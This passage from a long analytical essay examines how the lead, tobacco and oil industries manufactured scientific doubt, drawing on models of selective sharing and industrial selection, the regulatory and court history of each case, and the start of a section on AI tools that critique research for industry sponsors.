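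In a typical round, 20 scientists who each treat ten patients will together see about 110 successes and 90 failures. A policymaker who began with 25% confidence in the new treatment and read all 20 studies would end at about 95%.

Another policymaker also begins at 25%, but hears from only five of the scientists and from the propagandist. The five scientists' results typically contain five more successes than failures. The propagandist has about five misleading studies to share. If three of them found four successes each, one found three and one found two, together they contain 16 more failures than successes. The policymaker then sees 11 more failures than successes overall, and their confidence drops to under 4%. At these rates, a policymaker would have to hear from about 16 of the 20 scientists just to cancel the propagandist's effect.

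Part of the effect occurs because policymakers count a study twice when they receive it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues reran the simulations without double counting, the propagandist had less influence, especially over policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the pattern was similar.

The tactic also works only when the effect is hard to detect. If the new treatment worked 70% of the time, only about 5% of ten-patient studies would point the wrong way, and the propagandist would have little to share. By the same reasoning, the tactic suited tobacco companies better for second-hand smoke than for smoking, because more studies seem to show no harm when the increase in risk is small.

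### Why small studies help a sponsor

Larger studies are much less likely to mislead. With a true rate of 0.55, about 13% of 100-patient studies point the wrong way, and under 0.1% of 1,000-patient studies do. This matters for biased production, where the sponsor hides the results it dislikes. The table shows the results a sponsor could expect from 1,000 patients, depending on how it divided them among studies.

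| Patients per study | Number of studies | Studies pointing the wrong way | Surplus of failures the sponsor can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 450 | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | 26 | 79 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Under 0.001 | Almost none |

The patients and their outcomes could be the same in every row. The rows differ only in how freely the sponsor can hide results, because a large study forces it to publish successes and failures together or publish nothing. Nobody would take a one-patient study seriously, but the sponsor's advantage is still large with ten patients per study. A sponsor can get a similar choice of results without new patients by trying many analyses of one dataset, and AI could make that search much cheaper.

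Still, Weatherall and colleagues found that selective sharing often works better than biased production. Independent scientists produce the misleading studies at their own expense, and readers can't dismiss them as industry research. Fraud is riskier than either tactic and, in the model, unnecessary. Weatherall and colleagues recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists pool their small studies before publishing.

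### More research and "balanced" news

In the model, more research can make policymakers' beliefs worse when a propagandist shares studies selectively. Suppose the number of scientists doubles to 40 while the policymaker still has time for only five. Those five still contribute five surplus successes, but the propagandist now has about ten misleading studies to share, with 32 surplus failures. This problem is specific to selective sharing. When the propagandist has to pay for the research, more independent scientists always help. So if studies become cheap, officials will be easier to mislead unless they can also read more of them or rely on someone who has read them all.

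A long scientific debate can also hurt policymakers. Earlier work on such models had found that scientists often do better when they take longer to agree, because they are less likely to settle on a wrong answer after a chance run of misleading results. But when the propagandist has more influence than the scientists, each extra round pushes policymakers further from the truth. The companies that wanted to prolong the controversy over second-hand smoke therefore had reason to, even if they expected to lose the scientific argument.

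Journalists can unintentionally have a weaker version of the same effect. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their simulations with a reporter who gave policymakers one result from each side in every round. The "Fairness Doctrine" imposed a similar rule on US broadcasters from 1949 to 1987, requiring balance on controversial subjects. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but slowly, because the results supporting it were stronger on average. In the ten-patient example, a balanced pair of studies shifts the odds only about a quarter as far as two studies picked at random. Balanced reporting never did better in the simulations than reporting results at random or reporting all of them.

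### Do people allow for what they can't see?

The most questionable assumption is that policymakers treat the propagandist's results like any others. If they knew how the propagandist chose the results, the same five studies could lead them to the opposite conclusion. A reader who saw only those five and took them at face value would go from 25% confidence that the new treatment is better to about 1%. If the reader also knew that 20 studies existed and that the propagandist had shared every unfavourable one, their confidence should instead rise to about 84%, because about ten studies should have been unfavourable if the new treatment were worse.

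*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people reason this way. Participants estimated the average of six numbers, which a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the numbers that agreed with their guess, and added others only if fewer than three agreed. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting. They could therefore infer that, after a guess of "above 100", a missing number was probably around 70.

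Many of the participants in Enke's experiment ignored the missing numbers and averaged the ones on the screen. They did this more often when the arithmetic was harder, and a simple reminder that some numbers were missing cut the neglect by about half. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of similar neglect in an investment game. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) proves that a reader who averages the visible evidence behaves exactly like a perfect Bayesian whose only error is believing that the selection had nothing to do with the results.

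These experiments support the model's assumption better than one might expect, because the participants knew exactly how the evidence was selected. An official dealing with a tobacco company would know less about the selection but have much more reason to be suspicious. That suspicion is presumably why the companies worked so hard to have their evidence presented by people who seemed independent.

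Suspicion also does harm. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a sender who publishes one study and may then run others in private. If everyone knows that the sender can run at most three more, the sender can prove that nothing is missing by showing all three. If nobody knows the limit, the sender can't prove this, and readers may discount even true results. Cheaper research would make the limit harder to guess, which would hurt honest companies as well as dishonest ones.

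### Funding scientists who already agree

A sponsor can also influence which studies scientists produce without asking anyone to change a result. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown suggested that suppressing these irregularities might prevent heart attacks, but warned that the drugs could also make the irregularities worse. Lown's group judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to measure. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

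Drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs, where one speaker called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive". When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published prolifically and sat on government advisory panels. The faster method became standard, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

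Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid him, so he could honestly say that their money hadn't changed his mind. Holman and Bruner call funding people who already favour a company's position *industrial selection*. They simulated it with 20 researchers who responded rationally to evidence but used different methods, some of which made a harmful treatment look better than it was. The company funded the researchers whose methods favoured the treatment. The money let those researchers run more trials, and newcomers tended to learn their methods from the most productive researchers. Even modest funding made the group much less likely to reach the right conclusion, except when everyone used the same method.

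Public funding made the bias worse when the agency rewarded the most productive researchers, because the company's money had helped make them productive. The results improved when the agency ignored industry-funded work in judging applicants. This policy would disadvantage good researchers who had taken company money for good reasons, and Holman and Bruner expect it to be unpopular.

*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses how companies can use accurate, often high-quality studies to draw attention away from a product's harms. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) cites Coca-Cola's funding for research on how inactivity contributes to obesity. The tobacco companies' grants for research on other causes of lung disease worked the same way. Disclosing the funding would help readers notice such a pattern, but checking the individual studies would not.

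### When is a campaign worth its cost?

A campaign makes financial sense if the expected value of the delay exceeds the campaign's cost. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $50 million a year, and a campaign has a 20% chance of delaying it by two years. The expected value is $20 million, so a $10 million campaign would be worthwhile but a $30 million one would not.

*Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2015) models how this calculation changes as the science develops. The government sets pollution limits according to what citizens believe. The industry can buy evidence that its pollution is harmless, at a fixed price per unit, and citizens mistake this evidence for independent science. The industry never campaigns if the price is above a certain level. Otherwise, it waits until scientists are worried enough to threaten its profits, then buys just enough evidence to hold public concern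 at a chosen level. It has to buy more as scientists become more certain of the harm, until this costs too much and the campaign stops abruptly.

In one of their examples, the industry starts campaigning when scientists think harm is 30% likely and gives up when scientists think it is 97% likely. Throughout the campaign, citizens' estimate stays at 30%. The pattern resembles the sudden changes of position by some tobacco and oil companies, although lawsuits could also explain those. Cheaper evidence would make the industry start earlier, push public concern lower and continue for longer.

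When making a rule takes a lot of work, a campaign can prevent it by raising doubt, without convincing an official that the product is safe. *Merchants of doubt* (Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, 2020) models an official who relies on a campaign group for information and acts only if the benefit seems to justify the effort. In this model, doubt helps the company only when the effort required falls within a certain range. If rules are very easy to make, the official will act despite the doubt, and if they are very hard, the official won't act even without it.

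Within that range, a company can gain by casting doubt on the campaign group. In one example, the official initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the group is too extreme to trust. The company pays for an investigation that always labels an extreme group "radical" but also labels a moderate group "radical" half the time. The official knows about this bias, but a "radical" verdict still raises the estimate to 18%, which may be enough to prevent action. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon discuss a similar case, the attack on Ben Santer over his chapter for the UN climate panel, which targeted his credibility instead of the temperature data.

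Lower costs should therefore bring in more sponsors, including smaller ones. A company that would lose $500,000 a year from a rule would gain $200,000, on average, from the same 20% chance of a two-year delay. It wouldn't pay for a $10 million campaign, but it might pay for a $100,000 one. Lower costs would also make it easier for companies to act alone. If ten equal companies shared the $50 million burden in the first example, each would gain $2 million, on average, from the campaign. None would pay $10 million by itself, so they would need a trade association to split the bill. If the campaign cost $1 million, any one of them could pay for it alone.

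This prediction is an inference from the cost condition, since Bramoullé and Orset treat the industry as a single lobby. It also assumes the campaign's chance of success stays the same, which is doubtful. Officials who face many more campaigns might trust all of them less, and cheaper evidence would help the companies' opponents too. Bramoullé and Orset suspect that competition from an environmental group would make an industry spend more at first and might make it give up sooner.

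### How much delay did the campaigns cause?

A model can show that selective evidence can mislead people, but not how long it delayed any particular rule. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that smoking was a deep-rooted habit, even among doctors and legislators, and that tobacco companies gave politicians a lot of money. Governments also earned tax from cigarettes. Change might therefore have been slow even if the companies had never paid for a study.

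Smoking rates give this objection some support. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* (Smith, 2008), a review of 57 surveys, reports that American cigarette consumption fell by 6% in 1954, then rose again until the Surgeon General's report of 1964 brought another drop. The recovery followed the tobacco companies' "Frank Statement" advertisement, so their reassurance may have worked, but many frightened smokers go back to cigarettes without such reassurance.

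Doctors offer a better test because they could read the research themselves. If doubt kept people smoking, doctors should have quit sooner than the public, and they did. About 40% of American doctors smoked in the 1960s and fewer than 10% by the 1980s, according to Smith, while the rate among all American adults took about four decades to fall by almost half. This suggests that understanding the evidence helped doctors quit sooner. But their smoking rate still took some twenty years to fall, which is hard to blame on ignorance. The comparison is rough because the surveys defined smokers differently and the industry had also sent its sceptical booklet to doctors.

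Differences between countries also suggest that habit and custom mattered. In the early 1980s, 15% of New Zealand's doctors smoked, compared with 42% in Japan and 55% in the Netherlands. Doctors in all three countries had access to the same research. The industry's efforts probably varied by country too, so we can't use these figures to separate its influence from that of local custom.

In Britain, some of the delay came before the American companies had made their plan. Research that Ernest Kennaway published in 1947 pointed to cigarettes as a cause of lung cancer. According to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the Royal College of Physicians' 1962 report on smoking, the research carried little weight because people did not yet accept statistical correlation as an explanation. *Bringing you the best*, a history of tobacco sponsorship in sport, records that British cigarette sales did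 not peak until 1973. Doll and Hill had concluded more than twenty years earlier that cigarettes caused lung cancer.

The gap between countries was longer for lead paint. The US banned it in homes at least 44 years after the first nine countries had acted. Those countries showed that governments could act on the evidence of the time. But American paint makers may not have caused the whole gap, because many of the early laws protected painters, not children.

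Opinion polls are the least useful evidence for estimating the delay. In the oil industry's 1998 survey on the Kyoto treaty, people reported how hearing about scientists' doubts affected their views. But people are bad at judging how much an argument has changed their minds, and the survey recorded their reaction to one message, not the effect of years of advertising. Experiments with comparison groups, such as recent ones on persuasion by chatbots, can measure a change in opinion more directly, but even a large change would not show that a government acted later because of it.

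The best evidence of delay comes from single decisions. For example, Philip Morris's "sand in the gears" plan added two and a half years to the EPA's assessment of second-hand smoke. Documents connect the plan to a congressman's actions, so we can estimate the delay without guessing what the public would otherwise have believed. But the plan relied on political pressure as well as disputes about the science. The effect of the climate campaign is harder to judge because the Senate had opposed a treaty like Kyoto before the main advertising began.

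The objection about lobbying is weaker than it looks, because the same companies often paid for both the lobbyists and the scientists, and a friendly politician could use a scientist's doubts to justify a vote. Lobbying is therefore part of the delay the companies caused. It is a rival explanation only if we ask how much delay came from doubt alone, which we can't determine from the tobacco and climate records.

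Leaded petrol is the strongest case for a long delay caused by control of the evidence. The industry paid for nearly all the research for about forty years. Independent funding in 1925 could have revealed the harm much earlier, though probably not at once, since Patterson's and Needleman's methods did not yet exist. Officials were also reluctant to give up a useful fuel.

Weatherall and colleagues conclude that there are strong reasons to think the tobacco industry's use of science was an important cause of the long delay in regulating cigarettes. That seems right, but nobody can say whether the industry's use of science caused two years of the delay or twenty. Even two years would matter, as the example of leaded petrol suggests. If 68 million American children had toxic exposures from it over sixty years, each year of delay affected more than a million of them on average.

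## What defeated the campaigns?

Better science helped against the lead, tobacco and oil campaigns, but it never ended one on its own. Leaded petrol lost the American market in the 1970s and 1980s, after carmakers needed lead-free fuel and a court no longer required proof of harm. Cigarette companies lost mainly through lawsuits, though they still sell cigarettes. Oil companies have so far avoided losing either their market or a decisive lawsuit.

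### A car part that lead ruined

The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to strict limits on carbon monoxide and smog-forming gases from cars. Carmakers planned to meet them with catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust. Lead stops converters from working, so the EPA had to make unleaded petrol available whatever it concluded about children's health. A General Motors chemist had discovered the lead additive, but the company had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now needed converters more than lead.

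Converters alone would have removed lead only as fast as drivers scrapped their old cars. In 1976 about 90% of American petrol still contained it. The EPA therefore wrote a separate rule to cut lead on health grounds, and Ethyl and DuPont sued to stop that rule.

Two new employees did most of the work of drafting the rule. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recall that they got the job mainly because nobody else was available, and that sceptical colleagues left them alone because they expected the rule to fail. They are describing their own success, but they are frank about its weak points.

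The EPA's first proposal, in February 1972, depended on a formula that linked lead in the air to lead in people's blood. Industry witnesses attacked the formula at public hearings, and independent scientists also criticised it. The EPA published seven questions for scientists, including one about how dangerous lead in settled dust was to children. The answers helped the agency rebuild its case around the dirt and dust that children swallow near busy roads. The critics had found a real flaw, and fixing it made the final rule stronger.

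Although its staff thought Clair Patterson was probably right, the agency also avoided relying on his measurements because a case built on many studies was safer. His figures were hard to connect to a particular amount of lead in petrol, and the industry had attacked him so heavily that a successful court challenge to his work might have brought down the whole rule.

Much of the opposition came from inside the government. The health department told a senator there was "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol harmed the general public. Doctors who treated children poisoned by paint feared a fight over petrol would draw money away from them. During the oil embargo of 1973, senior executives told Bridbord and Hanson that removing lead was politically impossible. A lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary. Bridbord and Hanson think the rule might never have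 appeared without John Sawhill, a senior White House budget official who read the evidence and sided with the EPA.

The lead rule might also have stalled without a lawsuit. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked a court to make the agency decide, and in October 1973 the court gave it 30 days. The final rule required refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. The industry had warned that as many as 50 refineries might not survive. Only one refinery that closed blamed the rule, and it was small and old.

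### Five votes to four

The additive makers won their first appeal, when two of three D.C. Circuit judges set the rule aside. All nine of the court's judges then reheard the case and upheld the rule five to four. The decision, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), depended on what the Clean Air Act meant by an additive that "will endanger the public health".

The companies argued that these words required proof of actual harm. The majority replied that a threat of harm is enough to endanger people, just as a hurricane endangers a town even if it then misses. The EPA therefore had to show a "significant risk of harm". The judges wrote that they would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" when a law exists to prevent harm and the evidence is still uncertain. But the agency still had to give a rational account of the evidence, because they would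 not accept "hunches or wild guesses".

Ethyl also argued that the government could regulate lead from petrol only if it was dangerous by itself, without counting the lead in food and paint. The court replied that if a child had 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from the air and another 30 from food, neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the total would be. On Ethyl's reasoning, the government could never regulate any of the sources. The judges compared Ethyl's argument to asking how much harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone who has already swallowed fourteen.

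The ruling reversed the burden of proof that Robert Kehoe had defended since 1925. In 1977 Congress went further and changed the Act's wording to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger". But the court had decided the 1976 case by one vote, on weaker evidence than people now tend to assume. Needleman's study of children's teeth did not appear until 1979.

### The survey that recorded the fall

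From February 1976 to February 1980, a national health survey took blood from a large sample of Americans. Kathryn Mahaffey, a government scientist, had asked for the survey to test for lead. J. L. Annest and colleagues analysed the results in 1983 and found that average blood lead had fallen by about 37% in those four years, or 5.4 micrograms per decilitre, which implies a fall from roughly 14.6 to 9.2.

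The fall in blood lead remained after the researchers allowed for race, sex, age, region, season, income and whether people lived in cities. They found no sign that laboratory errors had caused it, and changes in paint or diet were unlikely explanations. Blood lead closely followed the amount of lead in petrol, even rising in summer, when people drove more. The EPA's economists later used the same survey and others to estimate that petrol had supplied about half the lead in Americans' blood in the 1970s. Experiments that changed the isotopes of the lead in petrol, so that researchers could trace it in blood, produced similar results.

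The phase-out also let researchers compare the same country before and after a large cut, a comparison that Kehoe's studies had lacked. Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey (2004), in *Applying Cost-Benefit Analysis to Past Decisions*, conclude that if the government had waited in the 1970s for a study showing that the benefits exceeded the costs, "we might still be waiting today". They are critics of cost-benefit analysis in general, but the dates support them here, because the early rule produced the evidence that later justified a stricter one.

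### The rollback that failed

The Reagan administration wanted fewer regulations, and in February 1982 the EPA asked for comments on whether to relax the limit on lead in petrol. It also proposed suspending a deadline for small refiners, which Congress had partly exempted until that October. Health specialists, companies, state governments and others sent hundreds of comments. By August the agency had concluded that lead was still a major health problem and that petrol contributed significantly to it, and in October it tightened the rule.

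The new rule closed a loophole. The old limit was an average over all petrol, so as drivers bought more unleaded, refiners could put more lead in each leaded gallon. The new limit of 1.1 grams per gallon applied only to leaded petrol. The EPA expected this to cut the lead used in 1990 by 58%, from 38.8 billion grams to 16.2 billion.

Small refiners sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the rule in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1983). Exxon, Texaco, Gulf and Sun had joined the case on the EPA's side. Large refiners had been meeting the half-gram limit since October 1980, while their small competitors could still use more lead, which was cheaper. The large companies had an obvious interest in making everyone follow the same rule, though their motives are inferred. By then the additive makers had lost their biggest customers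 as allies.

In 1985 the EPA cut the limit again, to 0.1 grams from the following January. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, calculated what this would do in 1986:

| Effect in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of refining | 608 |
| Less vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Children's medical care and special teaching | 600 |
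| Less pollution of other kinds | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |

The rule's benefits exceeded its cost by $1.3 billion. Lead corrodes exhausts and spark plugs, so the savings on maintenance alone were larger than the cost of the rule. The benefits would therefore have exceeded the cost even if an opponent rejected every study of children's intelligence. The estimate left out a possible $5.9 billion from lower blood pressure in men because those findings were too new for other scientists to have checked.

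Lead was also cheap to replace. Americans burned 89 billion gallons of petrol in 1970, so a cost of $608 million works out to less than 0.7 cents a gallon.

### What the phase-out left behind

Between the late 1970s and 1999–2002, the share of American children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98%. Less lead in food and paint contributed, but Bridbord and Hanson report that the reduction of lead in petrol probably mattered most. *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* (2026) also found a drastic fall in exposure in Utah, though two large lead smelters there closed over the same period.

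The victory over leaded petrol was incomplete. Other countries kept using it in cars until 2021, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, and small planes still burn it. Old lead paint remained on the walls of millions of homes. Rhode Island won a jury verdict against paint makers in 2006, but the state's supreme court overturned it two years later. Californian cities and counties reached a $305 million settlement with paint makers in 2019. The petrol rules did not require the additive's makers to pay for past harm or publish their files.

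### The Surgeon General and the free airtime

Nothing like the catalytic converter forced cigarettes off the market, so officials first tried to persuade people to quit. For the January 1964 report, Surgeon General Luther Terry chose ten scientists who had taken no public position on smoking, and he let the tobacco industry object to candidates. That made it hard for the companies to call the committee biased later. Smoking fell in 1964 but had largely recovered by 1966. Congress required a mild warning on packets from 1966 and stopped other authorities from demanding stronger ones. The companies later used the warning in court as evidence that smokers had known the risk.

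Television had a larger effect. In 1967 the US broadcasting regulator agreed with a lawyer, John Banzhaf, that cigarette advertisements presented one side of a controversial subject. Under the Fairness Doctrine, stations that ran them had to give the other side free time, and they broadcast about one anti-smoking message for every three cigarette advertisements. According to government figures, Americans smoked about 4,280 cigarettes per adult in 1967 and 3,985 in 1970, a fall of 7%.

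The companies then stopped opposing a ban on broadcast advertising, which took effect in January 1971. Once stations no longer ran cigarette advertisements, they no longer had to air replies, and most of the free anti-smoking messages disappeared. Those messages had hurt the companies more than the advertisements had helped them, and by 1973 smoking had risen again by 4%.

The economist James Hamilton estimated in 1972 that the anti-smoking messages had cut smoking by about 530 cigarettes per person a year, while advertising had added only about 95. These figures are rough because they depend on a few years of national totals and because several states raised cigarette taxes at the same time. Eugene Lewit and colleagues found in a 1981 study that the share of teenagers who smoked was about three percentage points lower while the messages were on the air.

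The evidence from a later campaign is better. The "truth" advertisements, funded by the 1998 settlement, told teenagers that tobacco companies had manipulated them. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared parts of the country where the advertisements ran often with parts where they ran less often. In 2005 they estimated that the campaign explained about 22% of the fall in smoking among school pupils between 1999 and 2002.

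In the models, balanced news slows people's progress towards the truth compared with a fair sample of the evidence. The broadcasts of 1967 are consistent with this because viewers in 1966 were seeing almost nothing about smoking except cigarette advertisements, and giving even a quarter of the airtime to anti-smoking messages was an improvement.

### Why states won where smokers had lost

From 1954 to 1994, smokers and their families filed about 800 claims against tobacco companies and collected nothing. The companies spent heavily on every case and successfully argued to juries that the smoker had known the risk and chosen to take it, even though their public position was that nobody had shown a risk.

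In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers were reporting on the leaked Brown & Williamson papers, in which the company's own lawyer had written in 1963 that "nicotine is addictive". Later that May, Mississippi sued the industry for the cost of treating sick smokers who relied on public health insurance. The companies' best defence had been that the plaintiff chose to smoke, which they couldn't argue against a state.

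More than 40 states eventually sued the tobacco companies, often with private law firms that would be paid only if they won. Liggett, the smallest of the big companies, settled in 1996 and later handed over documents and admitted that smoking was addictive. In 1997 the others agreed to a national settlement that would have limited future lawsuits, but it needed an Act of Congress, and the Senate did not pass one. Four states settled separately, and the remaining 46 signed the agreement of November 1998.

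The companies agreed to pay the 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They immediately raised the price of a packet by 45 cents, so smokers paid much of the cost. The price rise probably did more for health than the payments did, because higher prices deter teenagers in particular. The agreement also ended cigarette billboards and closed the Tobacco Institute and the industry's joint research bodies.

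States could spend the money as they liked, and they used most of it for purposes other than preventing smoking. Each payment also depends on how many cigarettes the companies sell, so a state that reduces smoking receives less money.

New research bodies soon replaced the closed ones. *Tobacco in Australia* lists, for example, the Institute for Science and Health, which British American Tobacco and Brown & Williamson funded. The settlement had abolished organisations that the companies ran jointly, but each company could still pay for research on its own. A 2017 review of one toxicology journal found that 76% of the tobacco papers by industry-affiliated authors reached conclusions favourable to the industry, and none reached unfavourable ones.

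### The racketeering judgment and Article 5.3

The US government brought its own case in 1999, under a law against organised crime. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the tobacco companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. Her opinion ran to more than 1,600 pages and made the contents of the industry's internal documents part of the court's findings.

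The penalty was much weaker than the findings. The government had asked for $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the law did not allow this. Kessler could order the companies to stop calling cigarettes "light" and to publish corrections. After years of argument over the wording, the corrections first appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, eleven years after the judgment.

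Other countries limited the companies' access to officials. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty took effect in 2005, and more than 180 countries have joined it, though the United States has not ratified it. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet the companies only when strictly necessary, to hold those meetings in public where possible, and to refuse partnerships with the industry and legislation it has drafted.

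Article 5.3 is unusual because it doesn't require officials to decide whether a company's evidence is sound, which saves expert time that a tobacco company can easily use up. It would be a bad rule for a field where the industry knows most of the relevant facts, since a biased critic can still be right, as the critics of the EPA's lead formula were. Officials lose little by applying it to cigarettes, because the main facts are settled. Governments apply the article unevenly, and its effect on smoking is hard to separate from the effects of the taxes and bans that strict governments also adopt.

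Scientists imposed a similar limit themselves. Three cigarette companies funded the Australian Tobacco Research Foundation, but in 1988 its entire scientific committee wrote to a medical journal that smoking caused disease. The foundation closed in 1994 as more researchers refused its money. The *BMJ* and several other medical journals stopped publishing tobacco-funded work in 2013. Such refusals made it harder for the industry to recruit respectable scientists, whatever it was willing to pay.

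### Why oil companies have not lost in the same way

Environmental lawyers tried to repeat the success of the lead case. In a brief that NRDC published, they relied on the Ethyl ruling throughout to argue that the EPA was wrong to leave greenhouse gases from vehicles unregulated. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that these gases count as air pollutants, and in 2009 the EPA found that they endanger public health. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions.

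The rollback of those limits has gone much further than the one in 1982. On 12 February 2026 the EPA withdrew the finding and repealed the greenhouse-gas standards for cars and lorries. The repeal took effect on 20 April, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests* (Jones, 2026). A coalition that includes Massachusetts and California has challenged the repeal, and the case was still pending on 19 November. The agency has also proposed to withdraw a 2015 finding about power plants. A coalition of 27 states, counties and cities opposed that proposal in November, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Revised Attempt* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

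Doubt about the science seems to have played only a small part in the final decision. According to the challengers' July court motion, quoted in Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), the EPA first relied on a draft report by five climate sceptics, the Climate Working Group. A federal court found that the group had broken transparency laws. The motion says that in the final rule the agency stated it was no longer relying on the report, but withdrew the endangerment finding anyway. Menton supports the repeal and considers the five among the top people in their field. If the motion is accurate, a government that wants to repeal a rule may not need to win the scientific argument.

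One of the EPA's reasons was that regulating vehicles would be "futile". This resembles Ethyl's claim that petrol had to be dangerous by itself to be regulated, which the court rejected with the example of the sleeping pills. Ethyl's argument was about whether a source contributes to a danger, while the EPA's was about whether cutting it would do any good. But the effect is similar, since almost any single source of a global problem looks too small to matter.

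The lawsuits for damages have moved slowly. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Suncor and ExxonMobil in 2018 over the local costs of climate change. Eight years later, the companies are still disputing whether the case can go ahead. They argue that federal law bars communities from seeking such compensation in state courts. The Supreme Court heard the dispute on 5 October 2026. *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (Thakore and Kim, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had urged the court to end the suit.

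The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). After the hearing, Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the case could go either way. It was still undecided on 19 November, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case. If the other eight justices split evenly, Boulder can continue its suit, but the result would not bind other courts. Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to protect the companies from such suits, much as the tobacco companies sought protection in 1997.

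These suits are also harder to win than the tobacco ones. Mississippi could count its bills for treating smokers, and a handful of companies had sold nearly all the cigarettes. Boulder has to connect its losses to emissions from the whole world, including those of its own residents. Exxon's scientists published much of their work, so a plaintiff can't simply show that the company hid what it knew. New York took ExxonMobil to trial in 2019 over what the company had told investors about climate costs, and lost. Few plaintiffs can use discovery to find better documents while courts are still deciding whether the other cases may proceed.

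The biggest difference is that lead was an additive, so refiners could remove it and go on selling petrol. Carbon dioxide comes from the fuel itself, so an oil company can't sell the same product without the harm.

### The conditions compared

| Condition | Leaded petrol | Cigarettes | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | Yes: Patterson's work, then the blood survey | Yes: studies of smokers from 1950 | Yes: temperature and carbon dioxide records |
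| Forced disclosure | No, not before the phase-out | Yes: lawsuits from 1994 | Very little |
| Plaintiff with money at stake | No: NRDC wanted only a decision | Yes: states with medical bills | Yes, but their right to sue is in dispute |
| Rival industry | Yes: carmakers, then large refiners | No, though Liggett broke ranks | Partly: wind, solar and electric vehicles |
| Cheap substitute | Yes: under a cent a gallon | No | For some uses, and only recently |
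| Favourable burden of proof | Yes, from 1976 | Partly: states avoided the "smoker's choice" defence | From 2009 until the 2026 repeal, now in court |
| Changed social norms | Partly: the environmental movement | Yes | Divided along party lines |

Independent measurement is the only condition that clearly held in both victories. It is probably necessary, since nobody could have acted on harm that only the industry could study. But it is plainly not enough, because climate scientists have had good independent measurements for decades.

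Both victories also involved a way around the industry's preferred standard of proof. A court accepted significant risk as sufficient in the lead case, and the plaintiff in the tobacco case had not chosen to smoke. Such a route seems necessary too, though its legal form can vary. Climate campaigners had one in the endangerment finding but may now have lost it.

How much the other conditions mattered seems to depend on the kind of victory. The lead phase-out succeeded without forced disclosure, but the tobacco settlements would have been much smaller without it, or might not have happened. Reducing smoking did not require a cheap substitute, but the existence of one for lead helps explain why lead disappeared from petrol altogether while cigarettes remain legal. Social norms changed most in the tobacco case, partly because of the campaigns against smoking, so the change was both a cause and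 a result of the victory.

Three cases can't prove that any condition is necessary, but they suggest that a rule is safer when powerful organisations would lose by its repeal, a condition the table leaves out. In 1982 the lead rule survived partly because large refiners had already paid to comply and did not want smaller rivals to avoid the same expense. The tobacco settlement survives partly because states want the money, though their interest in it is not entirely healthy.

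## Can AI produce research and criticism to suit a sponsor?

Even the companies that lost could keep paying for criticism of public-health research, and some of the people who wrote it are still working. Tony Cox, a risk analyst in Denver, has attacked research on the dangers of chemicals on behalf of Philip Morris USA and the American Petroleum Institute, among others. Noor (2025) reported in *Inside A Plan To Use AI To Amplify Doubts* that Cox was developing AI software to scan academic papers for claims that mistake correlation for causation. The American Chemistry Council, a chemical-industry trade association, is funding the software, according to Environmental Health News' *New AI tool raises concerns over industry's ability to sow doubt*.

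### Cox's automatic reviewer

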